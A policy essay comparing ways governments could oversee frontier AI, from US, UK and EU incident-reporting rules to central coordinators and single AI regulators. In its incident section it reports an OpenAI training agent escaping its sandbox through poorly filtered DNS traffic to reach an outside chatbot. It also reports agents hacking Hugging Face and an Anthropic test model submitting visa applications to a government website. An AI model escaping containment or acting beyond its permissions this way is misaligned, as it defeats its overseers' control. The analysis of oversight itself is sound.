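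The proposals differ most in who has to act first. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model and the company can then challenge the decision in court. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the developer has to join the programme before it deploys a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the company can go ahead until the government persuades a judge to stop it.

A court test would protect companies from a sudden letter like Lutnick's and require judges to explain their decisions. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to want that.

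The government would have to prove that a harm is both "imminent" and "catastrophic", and each is hard to prove. Testers often find a dangerous ability, such as skill at writing malicious software, but they seldom know who will misuse it or when. By the time they could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, somebody might already have copied the model. A lower standard for a short pause, with a court hearing a few days later, would protect companies nearly as well and give the government time to investigate.

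The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

### The fight over state laws

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, which federal law can do under the doctrine of pre-emption. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer releases the same model in every state and should not have to satisfy 50 sets of rules. A large company can afford the lawyers, but a small one might not. Opponents reply that Congress has produced no national rules to replace the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive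 order cannot override a state law by itself.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

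These laws deal with at least three of the gaps the British committee found. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California can reach them more easily than Britain can. The case for a single national rule is strong in principle, because the federal government has the classified intelligence and the best testers. But if Congress overrides state laws before it has its own incident-reporting rule, developers will have fewer legal duties than they have now.

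The administration has tried to fill this gap with an announcement. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents, and called this a national security obligation. It did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

Its statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its test model had submitted visa applications through a State Department web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department learned of them from the company on 8 October and had processed none. Anthropic may not have known in May about the first application, but a legal duty would at least have set a deadline for reporting the applications once the company knew of them.

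### An OpenAI model gets out

OpenAI's second escape of the summer is a good test of all these rules because it did little harm. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was working on an information retrieval task in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. After failing to reach a search engine directly, the agent found that the sandbox poorly filtered traffic for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS to send messages to a public chatbot outside the sandbox.

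The table shows the legal position in the United States, Britain and the EU at that time.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to be told? | No federal body; California only if the escape met its definition, which it probably didn't | Nobody, under any AI law | The AI Office, but only if the Act covered the model and the incident was serious |
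| Who could assess it? | CAISI or the NSA with OpenAI's consent; the FTC could demand a written report | AISI, with OpenAI's consent | The AI Office, if the Act covered the model |
| Who could decide what to do? | OpenAI | OpenAI | The Commission if the Act applied, otherwise OpenAI |
| Who could enforce a decision? | The FTC or California's attorney general, for breaches of existing laws | Nobody, under any AI law | The Commission, through fines or limits on the EU market |
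| Who answers to the legislature? | Several agency heads, each to different committees | Narayan | Virkkunen |

The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used that power to question OpenAI and six other companies about companion chatbots. So it could have compelled OpenAI to explain the escape, but it has far fewer people than CAISI who could judge the answer.

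California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When an agent reached a chatbot through a badly filtered connection, that probably met neither condition.

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to include a training run. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, and developers have to notify the Commission of some very large models before releasing them. Even if the Act did apply, the duty to report covers serious incidents, such as harm to people's health or disruption of critical infrastructure, and this incident caused nothing of that kind.

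OpenAI responded much more quickly and in a more orderly way than the table might suggest. Its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the company's account in 千龙网. OpenAI blocked the route in two separate layers of its defences. It also paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). ChatGPT continued to operate normally.

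The company told the public on 25 September, five days after the escape. It abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. No law had required the pause, so the company did not legally need anyone outside it to agree before ending it.

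OpenAI deserves credit for stopping work worth a great deal of money and for publishing what had gone wrong. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had already strengthened its test security after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and that those upgrades proved insufficient. An outside inspector might have found the weak DNS filter before the agent did. AISI was Britain's best candidate for the job. The White House's request to keep new OpenAI models from AISI became public the day before OpenAI announced the pause.

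OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This makes a legal power to stop a model more practical, because a government would not need to send anyone into a data centre. But no federal or British AI law authorises an official to give the order.

A worse escape would change the legal consequences more in some places than in others. Suppose the agent had copied its own weights, the numbers that make up a model, to a computer outside the company. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, this would be a serious security breach that the company should report within five days. Under California law, the theft or escape of weights is a critical incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, or if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. In Britain, OpenAI would still have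 no duty under any AI law to tell the government.

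## What can a minister, council or task force at the centre achieve?

Without waiting for a new law, a president or prime minister can appoint a minister, council or task force to coordinate AI policy, while departments and regulators keep their existing powers and duties. This is the mildest reform, and a leader can start it within weeks. It cannot give British officials the power to halt a deployment, since no department has that power. But it might help a lot with slow departments, contradictory plans and unresolved disputes.

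### Plans for a stronger centre

The most ambitious British plan is de Minckwitz's *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025), a report for Policy Exchange, a London think tank. Ed de Minckwitz, a former Downing Street adviser, thinks that Britain's political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures don't suit the speed and scale of technological change, and that gradual reform is no longer enough. City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* lists the main recommendations:

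- An Office for Superintelligence would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well prepared the government is. Its model is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal watchdog.
- A superintelligence council would bring together a dedicated AI minister from every department and produce rolling five-year and ten-year plans.
- Senior officials would have to take training in AI, and new programmes would prepare people for careers in advanced technology.

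The OBR is an interesting model because it has influence even though it cannot change taxes or budgets. It forecasts the public finances and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets. Investors in government debt read those forecasts. When Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without an OBR forecast, borrowing costs jumped, and Truss resigned within weeks.

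An Office for Superintelligence would have neither of the OBR's advantages. Ministers have not defined how much AI risk is acceptable, so the office would have no target to check them against, and nobody would charge the government more interest after a bad audit. Its reports could still embarrass a department into acting. In an audit in the autumn of 2026, for instance, the office might have asked who takes charge when an AI agent causes serious harm.

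The council has a different weakness. Its members would be ministers of state, a middle rank below the secretaries of state who run departments. If the health department's AI minister promised the council some engineers, the health secretary could refuse to send them. A ten-year plan from the council could easily become a list from which every department has removed whatever it disliked, as Scharpf's work on negative coordination would predict. Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI should be stronger, because its decisions can bind departments.

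Kanishka Narayan endorsed the Policy Exchange report as a backbench MP, before he became AI minister. Burnham has since given Britain one AI minister at the centre, rather than one in every department.

An earlier plan, Blair and Hague's *A New National Purpose* (2023), called for the government to dissolve its advisory AI Council and have a new Foundation Model Taskforce report directly to the prime minister. It also proposed a joint team between Downing Street and the technology department. Blair and Hague complained that the government's advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT made headlines, and that most of the expertise was in companies. If they were right, another council drawn from the same institutions would have coordinated the wrong advice.

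Brookes reports in *Canberra urged to unify AI policy sprawl* that Australian technology policy experts proposed a task force in 2025 that would report to the prime minister, with cabinet ministers overseeing a national AI strategy. It would have tried to reconcile competing work on business adoption, regulation and productivity. Cabinet oversight made sense because reconciling agendas usually requires a department to give something up, and cabinet ministers can agree to that. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, and the government does not appear to have created the task force.

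### Why departments listen to a coordinator

Money is the most direct source of influence. A coordinator with a budget can pay for work that a department would not fund, and one who approves departments' budgets can attach conditions to them. The right to comment on budgets is much weaker, though governments sometimes describe it in similar terms.

A coordinator also needs to see proposals early and, ideally, to be able to stop them. The White House budget office, for example, reviews many agencies' draft regulations before publication and can send them back. But a power to block proposals adds another approval step, which can further delay a slow process.

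Staff matter because departments know their own subjects better than the centre does. If the energy department says a data centre cannot have power before 2030, somebody in the coordinator's office must be able to judge whether that is true. Borrowed officials can help, but they will eventually return to the departments they are meant to challenge.

A statute makes a post harder to abolish and tells other agencies what they owe it. It cannot make a president listen.

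For a while, the leader's attention can make up for the lack of nearly everything else a coordinator needs. A coordinator who speaks for the prime minister may not need a formal veto, because departments expect to lose if they appeal to the prime minister. But the leader's attention is limited, and new crises will keep drawing it away.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, inside the business department, to obtain vaccines against Covid-19. About 200 were then in early development around the world. The taskforce estimated that each had only a 5% to 10% chance of being safe and effective, so it decided to buy several. It had deals for seven by mid-November, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of the seven would work was about 30%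 at 5% each, and about 52% at 10% each.

The UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* records an early agreement that the taskforce's work needed a ring-fenced budget, and in July 2020 the Treasury agreed to a £5.2 billion programme. A panel of four ministers, from the health and business departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, approved every vaccine deal. They could commit the government in one meeting, whereas an ordinary project might have gone to each department in turn. Officials also briefed Prime Minister Boris Johnson every week.

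Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who chaired the taskforce until December 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) how authority was divided. The taskforce could make deals directly with companies through the civil service, ministers made the large spending decisions, and the business secretary answered to Parliament. The division of authority in most AI bodies would be harder to summarise.

The taskforce still had to follow some ordinary rules. In Diplomat Magazine's *Westminster Reflections*, Bingham complains that it had to write a standard Whitehall business case full of overly detailed assumptions, and that the auditors' questions were time-consuming. Her frustration is understandable, but auditors should examine a body early when it is spending billions of pounds on products that might not work.

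The National Audit Office judged England's COVID-19 vaccination programme a success and good value for money but warned of staff burnout, as Markson (2022) reported in *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*. According to the audit office's report, *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022), the government had spent £5.6 billion by the end of October 2021, and 85% of adults in England had received two doses, against a planning assumption of 75%. The audit covered the whole programme, including the injections, which the health service organised separately.

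The taskforce was also lucky. All seven of its vaccines eventually won approval from Britain's medicines regulator. If each vaccine's chance of success had been independent and matched the taskforce's more optimistic assumption, the odds of that would have been one in ten million. The assumption was evidently far too pessimistic, and the scientists deserve much of the credit. Britain was not always ahead, either. It signed with Pfizer almost four months before the EU but only two days before the United States, and it ordered from Moderna about three months after the United States.

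It had less success with its third objective, lasting capacity to make vaccines in Britain. In 2020 and 2021 the government announced a further £141 million for a manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire, but in April 2022 the centre's board decided to sell it. The pandemic programme had turned out not to need its capacity.

Proposals to repeat the Vaccine Taskforce's success with a similar task force for AI tend to leave out the role of the medicines regulator. The regulator, not the taskforce, decided whether each vaccine was safe. It used powers it already had by law, and could have refused every product the taskforce had bought. British AI policy has a task force but no equivalent of that regulator.

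### The National Cyber Director

The United States created a White House cybersecurity coordinator in December 2009 and abolished the post in May 2018. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that it was unclear who was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. GAO suggested that Congress consider a White House post with enough authority for the job, such as authority over budgets and resources.

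Congress created the post of National Cyber Director, subject to Senate confirmation, in January 2021. The director reviews agencies' annual budget proposals and advises agency heads on whether the proposals fit the national strategy, according to GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024). Cyber policy specialists John Costello and Mark Montgomery warned early on that the law gave the director "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". Frazier (2026) quotes their warning in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* and thinks it has proved correct.

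The office nevertheless coordinated quite well for a time. Its plan for the 2023 cyber strategy had 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a completion date. Staff met the officials in charge every month and could take disagreements to deputy secretaries. By the staff's count, agencies had finished 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of the 2023 fiscal year.

GAO checked the strategy and plan against six features it expects of a national strategy, including clear roles and a proper account of the risks. The documents fully met four but only partly met the other two, because they lacked measures of results and estimates of cost. The office agreed to look for better measures but said it could not give cost estimates, partly because budget rules restrict what agencies may disclose about future years. So the office could show that agencies were finishing their tasks, but not whether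 the country was safer as a result or what the whole plan would cost. In September 2025 GAO still had three priority recommendations open with the office.

GAO mostly assessed documents, but the office's troubles have had more to do with people. The first director took office in 2021 and resigned in February 2023. An acting director then led the office for ten months. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) named the vacancy as a challenge as the new strategy was getting under way. An analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *Stakeholders identify challenges facing Cairncross as top White House cyber official* says the office also struggled under President Biden to work out its relationship with the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the same White House.

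Advanced AI then became a problem that crossed nearly every boundary the office was supposed to manage. By Frazier's figures, the office had 85 staff, and Trump proposed to cut its budget by $3 million. Neither Sean Cairncross, the third confirmed director, nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had advance notice when Trump called off the first signing of the order on testing models, and a coordinator who learns of the president's decision when everyone else does has little to offer the agencies.

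Cairncross left in November. He had reportedly lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). His policy chief had joined OpenAI the month before, and other senior staff had left after the June order (Otto, 2026, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*).

Trump first planned to have Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, run the office in an acting role. He then decided to nominate her for the permanent job and made Jay Clayton acting director until the Senate confirms her (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Clayton already directs national intelligence and chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

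Former officials disagree about what this means. One said in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Another thought the change could give Clayton more influence and concentrate authority in the White House. Both may be right, because Clayton can settle some disputes between the three jobs himself but has much less time for each of them.

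Frazier wants Congress to strengthen the cyber director's office, using the US trade representative as a model. The State Department led trade negotiations until Congress created a special representative in 1962. By the end of the 1970s that official had "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier would give the director similar responsibility for cyber strategy, authority to keep agencies' regulations consistent, and more say over the government's cyber spending.

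The comparison is good, but it supports a larger reform than a better adviser. The trade representative negotiates for the United States, so foreign governments and American departments have to deal with the office whether or not its head is close to the president. Authority over spending might mean that departments have to deal with the cyber director too. It would also take some authority from the agencies that now control the money, so it would be a small structural change.

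### Which record is a better guide to AI?

| | Vaccine Taskforce | National Cyber Director | Frontier AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Enough working vaccines | Better cyber security across the country | Safety, growth and better public services, which can conflict |
| Sign of success | Doses secured | Disputed | No agreed measure |
| What companies wanted | To sell the government a product | Varies by industry | Government contracts, but often few limits |
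| How the government got its way | By paying | Through other agencies' powers | Through several bodies' powers, some of them missing |
| End point | A supply of vaccines | None | None |

Some AI work resembles buying vaccines. A task force could obtain computing capacity for researchers, hire a hundred model testers, or pay to fix the software in every hospital. These jobs have countable results, and the companies involved would want the business. A well-funded central unit with quick approval from ministers might do them very well.

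Making decisions about frontier models is much more like the cyber director's job than like speeding up vaccines. Different agencies hold the information and the powers, private companies own the systems, and the work never ends. An AI company may also lose money if the government delays its model, whereas a vaccine maker had a strong incentive to deliver sooner. The cyber director's record is therefore the better guide, though it is less encouraging. But it covers only one office, and the 2023 plan suggests that a coordinator can achieve a good deal when agencies broadly agree and somebody checks on them each month.

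A government setting up an AI coordinator now would probably gain more from giving it a budget than from adding members to its council. The Vaccine Taskforce did well with money and attention but no statute of its own, while the cyber director has a statute but has often lacked money and attention.

In March 2023 China's Communist Party created a coordinating body above the ministries, the Central Science and Technology Commission, to direct science and technology policy. The science ministry does the commission's daily work, and it lost some of its own functions to other ministries in the same reorganisation. Scholars have studied bargaining between Chinese agencies since the 1980s, and the party has long responded to it by setting up bodies above the ministries. There is little firm evidence on whether this one has reduced rivalry between agencies, partly because it publishes very little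 about its members or decisions. Four months after the commission was created, seven agencies jointly issued China's rules on generative AI, so they could evidently agree on a text, but responsibility was still divided among them.

### When the leader leaves

The usual objection to central units is that they disappear with the leader who created them. They depend on that leader's interest, and a successor has little reason to keep them. Officials know this, so a department that dislikes a central unit can cooperate slowly until the leader leaves. The post of White House cybersecurity coordinator lasted less than nine years, and the role of AI czar was empty for about six months in 2026 after David Sacks left, while the president who had created it was still in office.

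One reply is that a unit with a limited task should end. The Vaccine Taskforce closed in September 2022. Its vaccine supply work became a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency, and its manufacturing programme went to the Office for Life Sciences. The closure was part of the plan's success, since Britain still needed vaccines but no longer needed an emergency team to buy them.

A statute can also protect a central post, but only partly. Trump's first administration abolished the coordinator's post. When he later lost confidence in Cairncross, he replaced the director but kept the office, which Congress had made more durable. The statute could not stop the office from shrinking or its director from losing influence, and a post can survive for years in that weakened state.

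The best British counterexample is AISI. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government launched in April 2023 with £100 million, and it has outlasted both Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer. Access to Sunak helped it get started, but it also had its own staff, who could test models for dangerous flaws, and later governments wanted that work done too.

Burnham could protect whatever his AI Taskforce does well by naming a permanent body to take over each of its jobs, and transferring the staff and money while he still has the authority to insist on it.

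## Would a single department or agency do better?

Some reformers want one body to hold the main powers over AI, so that it can act without first persuading half a dozen others. It could be a department under a cabinet minister, an independent regulator, or a small regulator that deals only with the most capable models and leaves their uses to existing regulators. The proposals differ greatly in which existing powers would move, and much of the promised benefit would come from new powers rather than from the reorganisation.

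### A department of AI

A full merger in Washington would take CAISI and a say over model exports from the Commerce Department, the lead on frontier testing from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and guidance on how agencies use AI from the White House budget office. One secretary could then have settled the dispute over who should test Mythos, because several bodies would no longer share responsibility for the same problem. But the new department would still lack the power to stop a release inside the United States, because none of those agencies has it now. It would also start with only the specialists it inherited.

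Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a very different department in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying such systems. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

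The summary does not mention moving anything out of Commerce or the NSA. Congress would give the department new powers, so the bill would put one body with real authority in charge of the problem, but the existing agencies could still disagree about everything else.

The pause would also give AI companies a reason to want Congress to staff the department quickly, because they could not resume their most advanced work until it was ready. Companies normally benefit when a new agency that regulates them starts slowly. But a badly run department could hold up the whole industry for years. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will lead the Senate from January, but President Trump could veto the bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September he called the idea of AI taking over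 the world a "HOAX".

Britain has tried putting one department in charge of a subject that affected all the others. Theresa May created the Department for Exiting the European Union in 2016, and it lasted less than four years. Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government told Dunton (2025) that officials elsewhere saw its staff as "upstart people telling us what to look into". Whitehall departments are used to taking direction from the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, but not from an equal. DSIT had similar trouble at first.

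This is a serious objection to a department that is supposed to get AI into hospitals and jobcentres. It matters much less for regulating developers, because a department can give OpenAI an order without the health department's cooperation. British law also allows only 21 secretaries of state at a time, so another subject might lose its place in cabinet to make room for an AI secretary. Climate change lost its department that way in 2016.

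### An independent regulator

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* starts with the age of existing laws, such as the Federal Trade Commission's main statute, which dates from 1914. American regulators can each deal with AI in their own sectors, but Brookings argues that their separate actions do not amount to a national policy.

The proposed agency would first identify a risk and judge how serious it is, so an online game would face less scrutiny than a system affecting national security. Industry experts and the agency's staff would then draft a code of conduct, and the agency would decide whether the draft was good enough. After that it would check whether companies followed the code and penalise those that didn't.

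Existing regulators would keep their sectors, so few responsibilities would move to the agency. Its powers over AI companies would be mostly new and would close the gaps in ownership and authority. Brookings also calls for "appropriately compensated experts", which is essential, since the EU's AI Office got its legal powers long before it had enough people to use them. The code of conduct is the weak point because companies know the most about their own models, so their experts would have a lot of influence over the draft. A small agency might struggle to tell whether an exception was necessary or just convenient for the companies.

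In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026), a law professor who ran the White House's review of regulations under President Obama, suggests a more familiar model, a commission of five. He argues that several members deliberate better than one. The commission might have to consult the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the budget director in certain cases. Sunstein would like it to be independent of the president, but the Supreme Court has recently rejected nearly all such arrangements, except for the Federal Reserve. He doubts that Congress could create another exception for AI. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

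Other safeguards can partly substitute for protection from dismissal. Poulos's *A Federal AI Authority*, a proposal from a congressional campaign in Massachusetts, would fall back on dedicated funding, staggered terms, binding standards for decisions and a parallel tier of state regulators. These would make an agency harder to pressure, but if the president can dismiss its heads, a few phone calls to the White House could still change its decisions. The regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants in Britain would not face this obstacle, because Parliament can protect a regulator's independence by statute.

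### A small regulator for models

Suppose a hospital buys a tool, built on a frontier model, that suggests insulin doses. A small central regulator would decide how securely the model's developer must contain the model, what the developer must report and whether it may release the model. The medicines regulator would still decide whether the tool was safe for patients. It could borrow the central regulator's specialists to find out why the model sometimes got a dose wrong.

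Under this plan, the sector regulators would give up almost nothing. The legislature would grant the central body new powers over developers, and the body could start with the staff of a testing institute. It would then be responsible for decisions that developers now make alone, and could overrule the developers. The plan would also spread scarce expertise better than having 13 British regulators compete to hire the same people, but it would not resolve overlaps between those regulators.

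The law would need to define the boundary between model and use carefully. If the toolmaker had retrained the model on its own patient records before the doses went wrong, each regulator could reasonably think the other should act, so the law would also have to specify which one acts first.

A cheaper option is to give the work to an existing department, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would do with the Energy Department. The bill's programme would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control (PYMNTS, 2025). In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

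A bipartisan House draft is milder still. It would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A president cannot easily drop a programme required by statute, but writing a programme into law does not by itself give it authority over companies.

### The Canadian case against merging

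In Policy Options in February 2020, Mark Robbins, a Canadian researcher and public servant, argued against an AI department. He compared AI to electricity, as Andrew Breeze of Ofcom would six years later. Robbins argued that a camera that identifies suspects has little in common technically with a translation program, and that rules for AI in traffic cameras have more to do with existing rules for traffic cameras than with AI that plays chess.

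This part of the argument has become less convincing for frontier models, since a single model can now translate a document and describe a camera image. It still holds for most uses of AI. For example, a transport official is better placed than an AI specialist to judge how long the police should keep pictures of number plates.

His administrative argument has held up better. He argued that a central department would draw AI specialists from all the others, which would then depend on it for every project. Canada had already tried something similar in 2011, when it created Shared Services Canada to bring the government's IT services together. Critics said the change made those services worse, and within nine years the government thought the new body needed "renewal". Robbins expected merging AI functions to require a "huge bureaucratic street fight" with hundreds of existing owners, for a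 benefit that nobody had demonstrated.

Canada has since appointed an AI minister, Evan Solomon. Maxwell, in *AI is not a sector*, complains that Prime Minister Mark Carney gave Solomon no specific mandate, so the appointment avoided a fight over responsibilities mainly by leaving his undefined.

Robbins would accept a reorganisation if the existing structure had a clear problem and the new one would obviously improve on it. Britain has no power to halt a deployment, which is a clear problem, but a merger would not solve it.

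### What overlapping bodies catch

The American political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) against reformers who treated duplication between government agencies as waste. He reasoned that if agencies fail independently of one another, each additional one makes a complete failure much less likely, just as cars have two separate brake circuits so that a single failure doesn't cause a crash.

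Suppose three bodies test a model and each has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A merged body that ran one set of tests would still miss it 20% of the time.

The benefit of having several bodies depends largely on their errors being independent. Suppose instead that the three bodies use similar methods, which cannot detect 10% of dangers, and that each body independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each body still misses 20% overall, but all three miss about 10% of dangers. Three offices running CAISI's tests would therefore add little. The NSA's hackers, a civilian laboratory and a medicines regulator would add more, because they look for different things.

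Overlap also produces false alarms. If each of the three bodies wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, about 14% will be flagged by at least one. And if a developer needs all three to approve a release, they become clearance points, and each one lowers the chance of approval, as with the hangar in Oakland. Landau's reasoning is a good argument for having several bodies that can raise an alarm, but it doesn't require them to agree on how to respond.

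Opponents of a single agency also worry about capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they could focus their lobbying and job offers on that one agency. With several agencies, a company that won over one would still have to deal with the others.

Events in 2026 suggest that this protection is weaker than it looks. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to the Treasury, which did not oversee AI testing, and technology executives got a presidential order postponed by going straight to Trump. When many officials have some influence, companies can pick the one most likely to listen. The public could watch a single agency more easily if it had to publish its decisions and its meetings with companies.

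### What reorganisation costs

Setting up a new British department has a direct cost of at least £15 million, according to the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019). Lost productivity can add as much as £34 million. The direct spending goes mainly on offices, IT and personnel systems (Johnstone, 2019, *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*).

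The productivity figure is an estimate. It assumes that 20% of staff lose 20% of their productivity for ten months, which comes to about 3.3% of a year's pay bill. This formula gives £34 million for the large business and energy department created in 2016, but only about £1 million for an AI body with 300 staff costing £100,000 each.

Aligning pay can cost far more than forming the department itself. The Department for Work and Pensions, created in 2001, cost £173 million to set up, of which £140 million went on aligning the salaries of staff from its two predecessors, £24 million was lost productivity and £9 million went on forming the department. A merged AI department could face a similar problem if it put highly paid model testers beside ordinary civil servants. It would have to raise other salaries, accept resentment or lose the testers.

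Lost time is probably the bigger problem for AI, because models improve so quickly. The Institute for Government quotes an official who said the business department created in 2016 took around two years to work properly as a single body.

Staff may also leave after a merger. Boris Johnson's 2020 merger of the aid department with the Foreign Office took more than two years and cost at least £24.7 million, and turnover among senior civil servants rose from 7.6% to 11.7%. Dunton's account suggests two reasons, both relevant to merging a testing institute. Aid specialists could easily find other work, and AI researchers have even better offers. Some aid staff also lacked the nationality required for certain Foreign Office jobs. GCHQ reserves its jobs for British nationals, so moving AISI into it could exclude any foreign researchers.

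Hallsworth, White and Halpern quote Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, as saying that the "frictional cost" of changing departments very often exceeds the benefit. But some mergers have lasted, including the work and pensions department. Before creating it, the government had a committee compare the options and run trials around the country. Tony Blair then expanded the department that the committee had not recommended, but the committee's planning helped solve many of the practical problems. Ministers who feel they have to act on AI within weeks are unlikely to prepare so carefully.

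These figures are for mergers and new departments. A new regulator would have fewer existing teams to combine, but it would still face the "high fixed costs in terms of time, budget and leadership focus" that the Institute for Government warned of for new public bodies (*Labour’s new public bodies are likely to come at a high cost*, The Guardian, 2024).

### Homeland Security and its many overseers

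After the September 2001 attacks, Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, the largest federal reorganisation in 55 years. The congressional committees that had overseen those agencies kept their shares of the oversight. Customs and Border Protection, one part of the department, still answers to seven House committees, according to Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021).

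The commission that investigated the attacks found 88 committees and subcommittees overseeing the department in 2004, and asked Congress to create a single main overseer. Congress instead added about 20 more, according to *INSIDE WASHINGTON*, an Associated Press report. In one two-year Congress, the department's staff took part in 289 hearings and 4,300 briefings and other meetings, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats (2014). That is eight or nine briefings or meetings every working day. Janet Napolitano, who ran the department, complained in 2010 that officials often spent more time responding to Congress than doing their jobs.

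Department heads seldom enjoy being questioned, so her complaint deserves slightly less weight. But the commission's vice-chair, Lee Hamilton, also told the Center for Public Integrity that oversight by numerous committees tends to lack rigour (*Is Congress failing on homeland security oversight*).

With 90 overseers, each committee can assume that another is watching. This is a problem for Landau's theory, which implies that so many overseers should catch nearly everything. In 2020 the department sent intelligence reports about journalists to officers deployed in Portland, Oregon, and Congress provided little oversight. Overlapping bodies are useful only if each has a specific job that it cannot leave to the others.

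Members of Congress have kept the system because overseeing homeland security brings them attention and helps them get re-elected. The commission's co-chair, Thomas Kean, called consolidating oversight "maybe the toughest recommendation", according to a task force report from the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands and the Aspen Institute. The Atlantic Council (2020) was still calling for a single authorising committee in each chamber 16 years after the commission's report.

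A law creating an AI department should therefore settle who oversees it, before committees have jurisdiction over it to defend. In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI to the two candidates to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. He wrote that it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu has privately proposed one for the House, Solender reports. Such committees could give Congress some badly needed expertise, but if the existing committees give up no jurisdiction, an AI agency would just have one more overseer.

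The comparison works less well for a small regulator. Homeland Security is the third-largest department in the American government, and it inherited the overseers of the agencies it absorbed. A regulator with a few hundred specialists and mostly new powers would inherit far fewer.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress established the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and in 1954 made it responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth.

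The US Atomic Energy Commission had most of what AI reformers want. It had expertise, money and the power to license reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it. During the 1960s, critics increasingly accused it of being too lax about radiation limits, reactor safety, the location of plants and environmental protection. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it.

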